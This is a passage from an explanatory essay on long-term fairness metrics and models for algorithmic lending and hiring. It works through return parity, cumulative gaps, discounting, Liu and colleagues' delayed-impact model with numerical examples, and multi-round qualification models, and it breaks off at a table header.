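That makes equal improvability the best of the three for this bank, but the bank must also decide how to measure effort. The basic formulas of Gupta and Guldogan and their colleagues treat the same change as equal effort for everyone. Heidari and colleagues measure effort by how far a person must rise in rank within their own group, which is why their $e_g$ depends on the group. For example, an extra £1,000 of savings might move an eastern family from the middle of its district to the top fifth, but move a family elsewhere only slightly above the middle. The eastern family's effort would then count as greater. This measure follows the economist John Roemer's view of equal opportunity and suits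 the bank's aim of comparing "equally able and willing people". It also assumes that differences between groups come mainly from circumstances, an assumption that Binns wants decision-makers to state openly.

The results also depend heavily on the limit on effort, $\delta$. When Heidari and colleagues tested three models on data about secondary-school students, the ranking of the models changed with $\delta$. They also tried a version of the metric that measures how much effort people need to reach a given gain, inspired by Amartya Sen's idea that fairness concerns what people are able to achieve. The same model was unfair to men, unfair to women or perfectly fair, depending on the gain they chose.

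Equalising prospects need not reduce accuracy much. On census data for about 196,000 Californians, Guldogan and colleagues cut the disparity in improvability between men and women from 3.1 to 0.6 percentage points, while the error rate rose from 18.4% to 19.3%. However, they calculated these prospects rather than observing people make changes such as going back to school.

Gohar and colleagues note that effort metrics cover only one step ahead and leave out effort people have already made. An effort metric gives the same result for an eastern family that has saved for years to get within four months of the threshold as for one that started there. The advice can also go out of date. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) reports a simulation using Gupta and colleagues' method in which refused people at first had to raise one of their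 two features. Fifteen steps later they had to lower both, so anyone who had followed the first advice would have moved that feature in the wrong direction.

### Metrics that cover several years

*Return parity* compares everything a group receives over time. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, model each group as moving between states, such as levels of credit, according to chance and the lender's decisions. If $u_t$ is the benefit in period $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, the group's return is

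$$V_g=E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t u_t\,\Big|\,G=g\Big]$$

and return parity requires $|V_1-V_2|\le\varepsilon$ for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The principle is equality of benefit over the whole course of the policy. A great deal depends on what $u_t$ contains. In such models it is often the decision-maker's reward, and a bank that equalised its own profit from each group could do so by charging eastern borrowers more. Gohar and colleagues describe work that gives applicants a separate reward of their own, which avoids this.

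Chi and colleagues prove that return parity is sometimes impossible. In their example, one group starts in a good state, the other starts in a bad one, and no decision changes anyone's state. Real lenders have more influence than that, but perhaps not enough to reach parity by raising the worse-off group's return.

*Cumulative gaps* extend a static metric by adding up its yearly values. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the groups' approval rates in year $t$. The cumulative gap can be the absolute value of the sum, $|\sum_t d_t|$, or the sum of the absolute values, $\sum_t|d_t|$. If one group is ahead by 10 percentage points for five years and behind by 10 for the next five, the first measure is 0 and the second is 100. The first fits the idea that groups should come out even in the end, while the second fits the idea that every applicant has a claim to equal treatment when they apply.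 The second is safer for a lender because the people who gain in year eight are rarely those who lost out in year two.

Adding up rates can still mislead when the number of applicants varies. Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, therefore add up the loans and the claims separately before dividing. With $S_{g,t}$ for the qualified applicants in group $g$ who get loans and $D_{g,t}$ for all its qualified applicants, they compare

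$$\frac{E\big[\sum_t S_{g,t}\big]}{E\big[\sum_t D_{g,t}\big]}$$

Suppose the bank approves every qualified applicant in a good year and half of them in a lean year, in all districts. In the east, 10 qualified people apply in the good year and 90 in the lean one, while elsewhere 90 apply in the good year and 10 in the lean one. Measured year by year, the gap between the east and elsewhere is zero, but over both years 55% of qualified eastern applicants get loans, compared with 95% elsewhere. This 40-point difference may be bad luck, but it is a fair complaint if the bank began advertising in the east only when money was running short.

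A lender can also measure only where things end up. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines long-term fairness as equal distributions of people's features across groups at a late stage. If $X_T$ is a person's situation in the final year $T$, the condition is

$$P(X_T=x\mid G=1)=P(X_T=x\mid G=2)\quad\text{for every } x$$

This comes close to Rawls's fair equality of opportunity if talent and willingness are similar across groups, but it doesn't constrain what happens to people before year $T$.

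### Horizon, combination and discounting

Suppose the bank is choosing between two policies. Under the closing policy, it would offer small first loans, which help slowly, and it expects yearly gaps in approval rates of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 points. Under the widening policy, it would relax its threshold at once, and it expects records to worsen as some borrowers default, with yearly gaps of 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points.

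| Reading of the gaps | Closing policy | Widening policy | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final year | 2 | 7 | Closing |
| Total over five years | 30 | 26 | Widening |
| Worst year | 10 | 7 | Widening |
| Total over six years, if the trends continue | 30 | 34 | Closing |
| Five-year total, each earlier year counting 20% less | 17.2 | 18.7 | Closing |

The final year matters most to someone who wants to change the conditions that later applicants will face. The bank has this kind of goal, since its target is for year ten. Eidelson's argument about patterned inequality also supports judging by the final year, because a growing gap of 7 points continues the pattern. As with Plan B earlier, this approach leaves out the people refused in the first years.

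The total fits the view that a refusal matters equally whenever it happens. It is the natural choice for utilitarians and for anyone who thinks the bank owes today's applicants as much as future ones. Strictly, though, they should count people rather than percentage points. With 100 eastern applicants a year, the closing policy leads to 30 fewer approvals than parity would, and the widening policy to 26 fewer. If the number of eastern applicants doubles from the fourth year, the shortfalls become 36 and 39, so the closing policy does better.

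Judging a policy by its worst year suits the goal that no group of applicants should ever face more than a set level of disadvantage. This resembles the Rawlsian concern for the worst-off, which Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, contrasts with the utilitarian sum. But Rigobon compares people, whereas this metric compares years. If new people apply each year, limiting the worst gap protects the cohort that applies in the worst year. If the same people keep applying, someone may be refused five times even if the gap was never very large. The worst-off may also be better off under a policy with a larger gap, so a bank that wants to give them priority should look at how they are doing and not only at the gap.

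As with Plans A and B, the result depends on the horizon. If the bank compares total gaps, one more year puts the closing policy ahead. If it compares only the latest year's gap, the widening policy is still ahead in year three, with a gap of 5 points against 6, but is behind in year four. The bank should therefore set the horizon, like its signs of failure, before it sees any forecast.

According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), earlier research defines long-term fairness as either a plain or a discounted sum of disparities. Discounting later years favors the widening policy because its gaps come late. Over six years, that policy comes out behind if each year counts 5% less than the one before, but ahead if each counts 10% less. Discounting is mathematically convenient because it keeps an infinite sum finite, but an applicant refused in year six loses as much as one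 refused in year one. If the bank is worried that distant forecasts are unreliable, it would do better to report a range for the later years than to give the harm in those years less weight.

A lender reviewing its record can also discount the past. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, keep a running account $Z_t$ of what each person has received:

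$$Z_t=\gamma Z_{t-1}+u_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much past benefits count, from not at all at $\gamma=0$ to fully at $\gamma=1$. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is alone for ten rounds and receives all the benefits, and then Bob arrives. With $\gamma=1$, the algorithm gives Bob everything until he has caught up, which seems hard on Alice, who took nothing from him. Discounting reduces this effect. It also makes learning feasible, because the discounted total of benefits can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest possible benefit in one round.

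Kumar and Yeoh justify discounting by computational need and by evidence that people care less about distant events and forgive old wrongs. Neither reason shows that old wrongs deserve less weight. At $\gamma=0.9$ a year, a loan the bank wrongly refused 30 years ago keeps about 4% of its original weight, so a bank that wants to repair its refusals from the 1990s would barely count them. Kumar and Yeoh consider full memory especially relevant to long-term healthcare and education funding, where past disparities matter. Jacobs and Wallach warn that mathematics can hide value choices from the people they affect. The residents who helped write the bank's goal could easily understand this choice if they saw the 4% figure.

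### Signs that a metric has come apart from its goal

If credit scores converge while savings and unpaid bills do not, the bank is probably improving scores and little else. This may happen when staff must meet a target, just as schools taught to the test after districts began to judge teachers by pupils' results. A bank employee could persuade eastern customers to take out small loans they do not need, just to build up a credit record. It is also a bad sign if the verdict depends on whether $\delta$ is six months or seven.

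Others appear only when the bank checks why the gap changed. Suppose it starts with approval rates of 40% in the east and 60% elsewhere, and the gap halves to 10 points after some years. The eastern rate may have risen to 50% because more people there can repay, which is what the bank wanted. It may also have risen because 20 discouraged eastern applicants stopped applying, so the bank now approves 40 of 80 applicants instead of 40 of 100. Or the bank may have cut the rate elsewhere to 50% by refusing creditworthy applicants, which is the case Thomsen warns about.

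The parity formulas allow a gap to narrow because the better-off group does worse. If the best return the bank can achieve for eastern applicants is 30 and the tolerance is 5, return parity limits everyone else to 35, even if they could have had 50. Chi and colleagues seek the highest returns within that limit, but here the limit itself requires the loss. Equal improvability also holds, at 0% for both groups, if the bank sets its threshold so high that no refused applicant can reach it. The bank should therefore publish each group's number of applicants, approvals and average outcome beside the gap, and count a narrower gap as progress only if the eastern figures have improved.

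## Modelling the effect of one round of decisions

With the metrics above, the imaginary bank can tell whether a gap has narrowed only after it has lent the money. To choose a lending rule beforehand, it must predict how its loans will affect borrowers. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple model for this, which later researchers have reused and adapted. It covers a single round in which a bank makes loans, borrowers repay or default, and their credit scores rise or fall. In the model, demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Either can even leave the group worse off than lending purely for profit would.

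### The parts of the model

Group A, the disadvantaged group, makes up a share $g_A$ of applicants, and group B makes up the rest, $g_B=1-g_A$. Each applicant has a score $x$, and $\pi_j(x)$ is the fraction of group $j$ with that score. The policy $\tau_j(x)$ is the probability that a member of group $j$ with score $x$ gets a loan, and $\rho(x)$ is the probability that an applicant with score $x$ would repay it. The model assumes that $\rho$ is the same for both groups.

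The bank earns $u_+$ when a borrower repays and takes a loss, $u_-$, when one defaults. Its average profit on a loan at score $x$ is

$$u(x)=u_+\,\rho(x)+u_-\,(1-\rho(x))$$

and its average profit per applicant is

$$U(\tau)=\sum_j g_j\sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,u(x)$$

The borrower's score rises by $c_+$ after repayment and changes by a negative amount, $c_-$, after default, so the average change for a borrower with score $x$ is

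$$\Delta(x)=c_+\,\rho(x)+c_-\,(1-\rho(x))$$

Adding this up over everyone who gets a loan gives the change in the group's average score, which is the policy's delayed impact:

$$\Delta\mu_j=\sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

Refused applicants add nothing to this sum, because the model assumes that a refusal leaves their scores unchanged.

If people with higher scores repay more often, then for any given number of loans, lending to the highest scorers first is best for both the bank and the group's average score. We can therefore describe each group's policy by either a cut-off score or the share of the group that gets a loan, $\beta$. Liu and colleagues plot $\Delta\mu$ against $\beta$ and call the result the *outcome curve*. It rises as long as the next borrower's score is expected to increase, and falls once it is expected to decrease.

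A policy causes *active harm* if it lowers the group's average score ($\Delta\mu<0$). It causes *relative harm* if the average ends up lower than it would under lending purely for profit. A policy that raises the average can still cause relative harm, for example by making too few loans.

### A worked example

Suppose a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and a default subtracts 150. If the borrower repays with probability $\rho$, the expected change in score is $\Delta=225\rho-150$, which is positive when $\rho$ is above 2/3. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so its expected profit is $u=5\rho-4$ and it breaks even at $\rho=0.8$. When $\rho$ is between 2/3 and 0.8, a loan raises the borrower's score on average but loses the bank money on average.

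| Chance of repaying | Share of A | Share of B | Average score change per loan | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | −37.5 | −1.5 |

With no fairness constraint, the bank lends only to people at 0.9. Group A's average rises by $0.2\times 52.5=10.5$ points and group B's by $0.9\times 52.5=47.25$. The next table shows A's outcome curve for a group of 100 people.

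| Loans to A | Borrowers who repay | Borrowers who default | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 | +10.5 |
| 50 | 39 | 11 | +12.75 |
| 56 | 42 | 14 | +10.5 |
| 84 | 56 | 28 | 0 |
| 90 | 59 | 31 | −2.25 |

Lending to half of group A raises its average the most. With more than 56 loans, the group does worse than under profit-seeking lending, and with more than 84, its average falls.

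Demographic parity requires the same lending rate in both groups but doesn't say which rate. The bank picks the most profitable one. Liu and colleagues prove that it will keep raising the common rate as long as

$$g_A\,u(x_A)+g_B\,u(x_B)>0$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the scores of the next people in line. Take 1,000 applicants, of whom 220 belong to A. If the bank raises the common rate from 50% to 90%, it makes 88 more loans in A, which lose $88\times 1.5=132$, and 312 more in B, which earn $312\times 0.5=156$. It comes out 24 ahead, so it lends to 90% of both groups and A's average falls by 2.25 points.

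If A has 300 of the 1,000 applicants, the same step adds 120 loans in A, which lose 180, and 280 in B, which earn 140. The bank therefore stops at 50%, and A's average rises by 12.75 points. Three profitable loans in B offset the loss on one bad loan in A, so the bank goes up to 90% whenever A is less than a quarter of applicants. A smaller minority is in more danger because the bank's losses on it are smaller relative to its profits elsewhere.

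Equal opportunity compares only people who would repay. There are 64 of them in every 100 members of A ($18+21+25$) and 86 in every 100 members of B ($81+5$). Lending to half of A reaches 39 of the 64, or 61%, and the bank reaches the same proportion in B by lending to 58% of that group. The condition for going further resembles the one for parity, with each profit divided by the borrower's chance of repaying and multiplied by the group's average chance, $\bar\rho_j$:

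$$g_A\,\bar\rho_A\frac{u(x_A)}{\rho(x_A)}+g_B\,\bar\rho_B\frac{u(x_B)}{\rho(x_B)}>0$$

The division is needed because when fewer borrowers repay, the bank has to make more loans to reach one more repayer. With 220 applicants from A, the next step would gain the bank 124 on B but lose it 140 on A, so the bank stays at half of A. It takes the step only if A makes up less than about 20% of applicants.

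| A's share of applicants | Loans to A under parity | Change in A's average | Loans to A under equal opportunity | Change in A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | −2.25 | 93% | −3.2 |
| 22% | 90% | −2.25 | 50% | +12.75 |
| 30% | 50% | +12.75 | 50% | +12.75 |

The members of A are the same in all these rows. Parity at a rate of 50% would have helped them in every case, and the harm comes from letting a bank that maximises profit choose the rate. A regulator who required parity would therefore also need to monitor the rate.

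### What Liu and colleagues prove in general

Profit-seeking lending never causes active harm in the model if every loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's score on average. This requires $u_-/u_+$ to be below $c_-/c_+$, and in the example −4 is below −2. Liu and colleagues consider the assumption natural because a bank risks the whole sum it lends to earn only the interest. The assumption fails for a lender that loses little when people default. If the bank in the example could seize enough property to cut its loss on a default from 4 to 0.8, it would lend to everyone in A and lower the group's average score by 6 points.

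Both metrics can improve on profit-seeking lending, for some range of group sizes, when the unconstrained bank lends too little to A and considerably more to B. Both can also cause harm by raising lending to A too much. Parity causes active harm if A is a small enough part of the population and lending to A at B's unconstrained rate would lower A's average, as it does in the example.

Neither metric is always safer than the other, but Liu and colleagues found three conditions that together favour equal opportunity: the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that A's is shifted down, the chance of repaying rises in a straight line with the score, and lending to everyone above A's average score would help A. Under these conditions, parity causes active harm at some group sizes where equal opportunity doesn't, and equal opportunity also raises A's average wherever parity does.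 In the worked example, the groups' distributions have different shapes, so equal opportunity can do slightly more damage than parity when A is 10% of applicants.

Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the group it is meant to protect. In a hypothetical example, half of A has a 0.9 chance of repaying and the other half has a 0.1 chance, while 60% of B has a 0.9 chance and 40% has a 0.7 chance. An unconstrained bank lends to 50% of A and 60% of B. It reaches 90% of the people in A who would repay but only 66% of those in B, so A is the favoured group by this metric. If A is a minority, the cheapest way for the bank to equalise these rates is to cut lending to A from 50% to about 37%, which lowers A's average gain from 26 points to 19. Parity can't reduce lending to A as long as the unconstrained bank lends to a smaller share of A than of B.

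### The experiment with real credit scores

To see whether these cases arise with realistic numbers, Liu and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores run from 300 to 850, and the data record whether people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. They compared black and non-Hispanic white people, setting the groups at 18% and 82% of the population, and used the same gain of 75 points and loss of 150 as in the worked example.

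When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score, while equal opportunity and profit-seeking lending raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the policies caused active harm. At that ratio, the bank lends only to people who are at least about 91% likely to repay, well above the borrower's break-even point of 67%, so a fairness constraint can add more loans that help borrowers.

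The experiment used real score distributions and repayment records, but it involved no actual loans and did not measure changes in anyone's score. Unlike the theory, it lets the chance of repaying at a given score differ between the groups, as it did in the data. Liu has published the code as *delayedimpact*, and WhyNot, a public collection of simulators, includes a version with adjustable parameters.

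In *Not So Fair*, Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise with trained classifiers instead of cut-offs. They generated 100,000 artificial applicants from the same data and tested five fairness constraints. With a gain of 75 and a loss of 150, parity gave the black group its worst result in all four types of classifier. Most of the other constraints also left the group worse off than no constraint, but error-rate parity, which requires the classifier to be wrong equally often in each group, changed little.

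The set-up partly explains this result. A classifier trained for accuracy predicts repayment whenever the chance is above one half, but these borrowers need a chance above two thirds to gain on average. The lender therefore already makes some harmful loans, and a constraint that widens lending adds more. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried a version in which repaying added about 150 points and defaulting took away about 75, so borrowers needed only a chance above one third. Parity still came last, which the set-up explains less easily. The differences between constraints shrank when the disadvantaged group became the majority, in line with the role of group size in Liu and colleagues' theory.

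### When the bank underestimates a group

The analysis so far assumes that the bank knows everyone's chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues show that if the bank systematically underestimates the scores of group A, it lends to a smaller share of A than it would with accurate scores. This holds under profit-seeking and under parity, and it holds under equal opportunity with one further condition. When scores are underestimated, profit-seeking lending misses more of the potential gains, so a constraint that increases lending is more likely to help.

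The effect of parity depends greatly on which borrowers the bank underestimates. Suppose the bank in the example mistakes half of A's best borrowers for people with a 0.7 chance. Without a constraint, it now lends to only 10% of A, and the group's average rises by 5.25 points. If A is 30% of applicants, parity still brings lending up to half the group and the gain to 12.75, so it adds 7.5 points instead of 2.25. If A is 22% of applicants, parity still lowers its average by 2.25, because the bank's estimate of the people at 0.5 was correct. If their true chance were 0.7, the same lending would raise A's average by 15.75 points.

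Real credit scores appear to contain serious errors. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used American score with a machine-learning model that uses the same kind of information. The score put 41% of consumers in the wrong risk category, including 70% of those just below prime. The model usually ranked young, low-income and minority borrowers higher than the score did, especially those who went on to repay, partly because it gave less weight to the length of a credit history. But this finding is about rank, and other American data show that Black borrowers fall behind on debts more often than others with the same score. So a lender can't assume that scores understate a whole group's ability to repay.

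### Maximising the group's gain directly

If a bank can predict score changes well enough to warn that parity will do harm, it can use the same predictions to choose a better policy. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's gain while limiting the profit that the bank gives up:

$$\max_{\tau_A}\ \Delta\mu_A(\tau_A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U^{\text{max}}-U(\tau)<\delta$$

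$U^{\text{max}}$ is the profit without any such aim, and $\delta$ is the bank's budget for helping the group. The solution is again a cut-off. The bank lends to A until it reaches the top of the outcome curve or its budget runs out. The table compares this with the other policies when 300 of the 1,000 applicants are in A and the budget is large enough to reach the top.

| Policy | Loans to A / B | Change in A's average | Change in B's average | Bank's profit |
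|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20% / 90% | +10.5 | +47.25 | 345 |
| Demographic parity | 50% / 50% | +12.75 | +26.25 | 160 |
| Equal opportunity | 50% / 58% | +12.75 | +30.6 | 189 |
| Greatest gain for A | 50% / 90% | +12.75 | +47.25 | 300 |

The last policy helps A as much as either metric does, at about a quarter of the cost of parity, and B loses nothing. Under both metrics, the bank achieves equality here largely by refusing people in B who are very likely to repay, so Thomsen's objection applies again. The imaginary bank's goal statement rules out such refusals. It also rules out loans that the bank expects to leave borrowers poorer. If scores were a good measure of wealth, this promise alone would keep the bank from expanding lending to A past the peak of the outcome curve.

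Yet the gap between the two averages grows by 34.5 points under the last policy and by only 13.5 under parity. A bank that had promised only to narrow the gap would have to prefer parity. The formula doesn't refer to group B, so it serves the goal of improving A's position but not the goal of equality between the groups. None of the four policies narrows the gap in a single round, because B has so many more members who are ready to benefit from a loan.

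A bank could also aim for parity without requiring it, by deducting a penalty from its profit for each percentage point of difference in lending rates. Liu and colleagues show that raising this penalty moves the bank from profit-seeking lending towards full parity. With 220 applicants from A, any penalty between 1.1 and 3.3 units of profit per point leads the bank to lend to half of A and 90% of B, which is the best result for A. Above 3.3, the bank starts making the harmful loans. A moderate penalty can therefore work where strict parity fails, but the bank would need the outcome model to set it.

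Different cut-offs for different groups may also face legal challenges, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In this example the bank could avoid such challenges by lending to everyone with at least a 0.7 chance of repaying, because nobody in B has a chance between 0.5 and 0.9. In a real city many people in B would qualify under the lower cut-off, and the policy would cost the bank more.

### Refusals may do harm

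The model treats a refusal as harmless. Liu and colleagues defend this for credit scores, since a rejected application lowers a score only slightly compared with a default. They add that the cost of wrongly refusing people still appears in the model, as a widening gap between the groups. They also give a version with separate average effects for people who get a loan, $\Delta_p$, and people who don't, $\Delta_n$:

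$$\Delta\mu_j=\sum_x \pi_j(x)\big[\tau_j(x)\,\Delta_p(x)+(1-\tau_j(x))\,\Delta_n(x)\big]$$

Suppose each refusal does as much damage as losing 20 points, perhaps because the applicant has to close a shop or borrow from a more expensive lender. Profit-seeking lending refuses 80% of A, so the group's average change falls from +10.5 to −5.5. Lending to 90% of A gives −4.25, and it becomes the better of the two policies for the group once a refusal does more than about 18 points of damage. The theorems apply to this version only if profit-seeking lending still does the group no harm on average. Here it does harm, so they do not apply.

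A loss of 18 points is implausible if the bank cares only about credit scores, but quite plausible if the score represents how well people's lives are going, as it often does in this literature. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* adapts the same lending model but counts refusals as a harm to applicants, and finds conditions under which a fairer policy later benefits the lender as well.

### The assumed score changes

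The gain of 75 and loss of 150 are assumptions, and the harm from parity depends on them. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have measured how credit scores change when people fall at least 90 days behind on a student loan. From 2016 to 2019, people who started below 620 lost 87 points on average, while those who started at 760 or higher lost 171 (Liberty Street Economics, *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments*, 2025). The pattern was similar in early 2025, with average losses of 74 points for people who started below 620 and 177 for those above 720 (Liberty Street Economics, *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble*, 2025).

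A flat loss of 150 is therefore about right for people in the middle but about twice what it should be for those at the bottom, who are the people parity adds as borrowers. If the half of A with a 0.5 chance of repaying would lose only 87 points on a default, lending to 90% of A would change the group's average by +10.35 instead of −2.25, almost the same as under profit-seeking lending. With a loss of 74 points, the change would be +12.95, slightly better than lending to only half the group. In both cases, the active harm in the worked example disappears.

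This doesn't show that such loans are safe. The gain of 75 is still a guess, and missing a student loan payment is different from defaulting on a new business loan. People with low scores also lose fewer points partly because they have less to lose. Lenders would probably have turned them down even before the drop. Falling behind can still do them serious financial harm that a credit score barely reflects. In May 2025, for example, the US government resumed taking money from the wages, tax refunds and Social Security payments of people who had defaulted on student loans.

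A bank with suitable records may not need an assumed formula. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a method that uses observed outcomes instead, such as applicants' savings rate or debt relative to income two years after a decision. The method can use any measure of impact the bank can observe, so it also reduces the dependence on credit scores. But the bank must already have followed people for those two years.

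### One score and one average

Even accurate figures for each score would not be enough if people with the same score respond differently to a loan. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) studies a product much like the small first loans the imaginary bank plans to offer. A credit union in St. Louis set aside $600 for each borrower and released $50 after each of 12 monthly payments of about $54. It reported the payments to credit bureaus, so borrowers could build a credit record with little risk to the lender.

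More than 1,500 interested members took part. The researchers required a random subset to complete an online course before getting the loan, which cut take-up from 30% to 12%. Comparing the two groups showed no average effect on credit scores. But after six months, the estimated effect was a gain of 15 points among the third of members with the least existing instalment debt and a loss of 17 among the third with the most. The members with the most debt fell behind more often, mainly on their other loans.

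In the model's terms, $\Delta$ depended on existing debts as well as on the score. The imaginary bank would probably do more good by offering its first loans to people without other instalment debt than by using a cut-off score alone. Liu and colleagues see the same difficulty in college admissions, where they doubt that one number gives enough information about a student.

The group average does not show how many members gain and how many lose, which also matters when choosing a lending policy. Compared with profit-seeking lending, parity at 90% means that, of every 100 members of A, 41 more repay a loan and gain 75 points, while 29 more default and lose 150. The average is therefore lower, although more people gain than lose. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off will care most about the 29, while someone who wants as many people as possible to build a credit record may accept the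 risk. Liu and colleagues leave individual outcomes and the spread of scores to future work, so a lender using their model has to report these separately.

### Only one round

Liu and colleagues chose a single round because the designers of a system usually know when they will next review it, and because over longer periods changes in the wider economy may matter more than the bank's decisions. That suits a lender that revises its policy every year or two. But a missed payment stays on an American credit report for seven years, so the next review will come long before the default leaves the borrower's report. A good first loan can also have later benefits that the first change in score doesn't capture, such as a business that survives and hires people from the same district. The bank could run the model again on the changed scores, but that would require further assumptions about who applies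 next and how they respond to the policy.

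## Modelling how people change over many rounds

To follow a population through many rounds, a model needs a rule for how people become qualified and how they stop being qualified. The simplest rule uses two numbers. In each round, a share $s$ of a group's qualified members stay qualified, and a share $r$ of its unqualified members become qualified. If $q_t$ is the share of the group that is qualified in round $t$, then

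$$q_{t+1}=s\,q_t+r\,(1-q_t)$$

The group is at an *equilibrium* when another round under the same policy leaves $q$ unchanged. This happens when as many people lose the qualification as gain it, which gives

$$q^*=\frac{r}{1-s+r}$$

With $s=0.9$ and $r=0.1$, half the group is qualified at equilibrium; with $r=0.2$, 67% is. The starting level does not affect the long-run level, because each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $s-r$.

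Suppose these figures describe two groups of job applicants. A quota can make an employer hire both groups at the same rate, but if it doesn't change $r$ and $s$, the first group stays at 50%. When the quota ends, the employer has the same reason as before to hire fewer people from that group. Such a quota must therefore be permanent, which is a problem where the law requires these measures to be temporary. Raising the first group's $r$ from 0.1 to 0.2, perhaps through training, removes the cause of the gap. The group rises from 50% to 55% after one round and to about 64% after five.

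The training has to last too, because the group drifts back to 50% if $r$ returns to 0.1. Temporary help has a permanent effect only if it changes $r$ or $s$ for good. This could happen if qualified relatives and neighbours make it easier for others to qualify. For example, let $s=0.9$, and let $r$ be 0.05 when less than half the group is qualified and 0.2 otherwise. The group then has two equilibria, at 33% and 67%. If the qualified share starts at 33%, one round of training that raises $r$ to 0.2 brings it to 43%, and it then falls back to 33%. Two rounds bring it just above 50%, and it then rises to 67% without further training.

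### Selection can help or discourage

In the model of Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, $r$ and $s$ depend on the decisions people receive. Let $r_1$ be the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified after being selected, $r_0$ the chance after a refusal, and $f$ the share of unqualified people whom the decision-maker selects. Then

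$$r=f\,r_1+(1-f)\,r_0$$

and a similar formula gives $s$. The decision-maker sees only a feature such as a test score. In each round it sets the thresholds that bring the most immediate profit, with or without a fairness constraint.

Selection may help people become qualified, for instance because a job teaches skills. It may also reduce their motivation, because they already have what they wanted. Suppose qualified people stay qualified with probability $s=0.9$, and unqualified people become qualified with probability $r_1=0.14$ if selected and $r_0=0.06$ if not. If a fairness constraint raises the share of unqualified people who are selected from 20% to 50%, the equilibrium share of qualified people rises from 43% to 50%. If we swap $r_1$ and $r_0$, the same constraint lowers it from 55% to 50%.

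Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for demographic parity and equal opportunity. When scores mean the same in both groups but the groups respond differently to decisions, neither metric can widen the equilibrium gap if the leg-up effect dominates, and neither can narrow it if loss of motivation dominates. In both cases, the disadvantaged group never overtakes the other.

The results are different when both groups respond alike but the unqualified members of one group tend to score lower. If being selected makes people more likely to be qualified later, and the profit from a qualified person is large enough, equal opportunity narrows the gap in qualification. Parity may also narrow the gap, or may reverse it. If two groups would have become equally qualified without either constraint, but their scores follow different distributions, imposing either one creates a gap.

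These theorems assume a single equilibrium, and even then the population may never settle there. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations that started from the COMPAS data and used invented response rates. Where they assumed that detention makes reoffending less likely, the reoffending rate kept oscillating in 29% of the settings they tried. A high reoffending rate leads to more detention, which lowers the rate and so leads to less detention.

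Zhang and colleagues also work out when some choice of thresholds could make the groups equally qualified. If $s$ stays at 0.9 and selection policy can move $r$ between 0.05 and 0.1 in group 1 and between 0.08 and 0.2 in group 2, group 1 can reach any equilibrium from 33% to 50%, and group 2 can reach any from 44% to 67%. Equality is possible only between 44% and 50%, so the decision-maker would have to hold group 2 below what it could achieve, and Thomsen's objection to levelling down applies. If the best $r$ for group 1 were 0.07, its maximum would be 41% and no thresholds could produce equality. Support that improves people's chances directly, such as training for refused applicants, avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues show that raising any of a group's response rates raises its equilibrium.

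### Workers who anticipate the standard

People may also respond to decisions they expect. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) modelled workers from two groups, B and W, who face the same range of costs of learning a skill. Each worker decides whether to learn it and then meets an employer, who sees the worker's group and an imperfect test result. The employer assigns the worker to a demanding, well-paid job or to an ordinary one.

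If employers expect few B's to have the skill, they require better test results from them. Fewer B's then acquire the skill, which confirms the stereotype, as in Eidelson's argument. No single employer can break this pattern, because workers don't know in advance which employer they will meet.

A numerical example adapted from Coate and Loury shows how a quota can make matters worse. The demanding job is worth 0.7 to a worker, and the cost of acquiring the skill is spread evenly across workers from 0 to 1. Of the skilled workers, 70% pass the test and 30% get an unclear result. Of the unskilled, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. An employer loses 1.5 times as much from an unskilled worker in the demanding job as it gains from a skilled one. It therefore gives the job to a worker with an unclear result only if that worker is at least 60% likely to be skilled.

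Employers accept W's with unclear results. Acquiring the skill raises a W's chance of getting the job from 20% to 100%, which is worth $0.7\times0.8=0.56$, so 56% of W's acquire it. A W with an unclear result is then 66% likely to be skilled, which is high enough for employers to accept them. Employers reject B's with unclear results, so acquiring the skill raises a B's chance of getting the job from 0 to 70%. That is worth 0.49, so 49% of B's acquire it, and a B with an unclear result is 59% likely to be skilled, which is just too low for employers to accept them.

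Now the government requires employers to put the same share of each group in demanding jobs. B's are only 5% of workers, so employers lose the least money by treating W's as before, promoting every B with an unclear test result and also promoting some B's who failed. But B's have less reason to acquire the skill if they might be promoted even after failing. The process settles when employers promote about a fifth of the B's who fail.

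| | W's | B's before the quota | B's under the quota |
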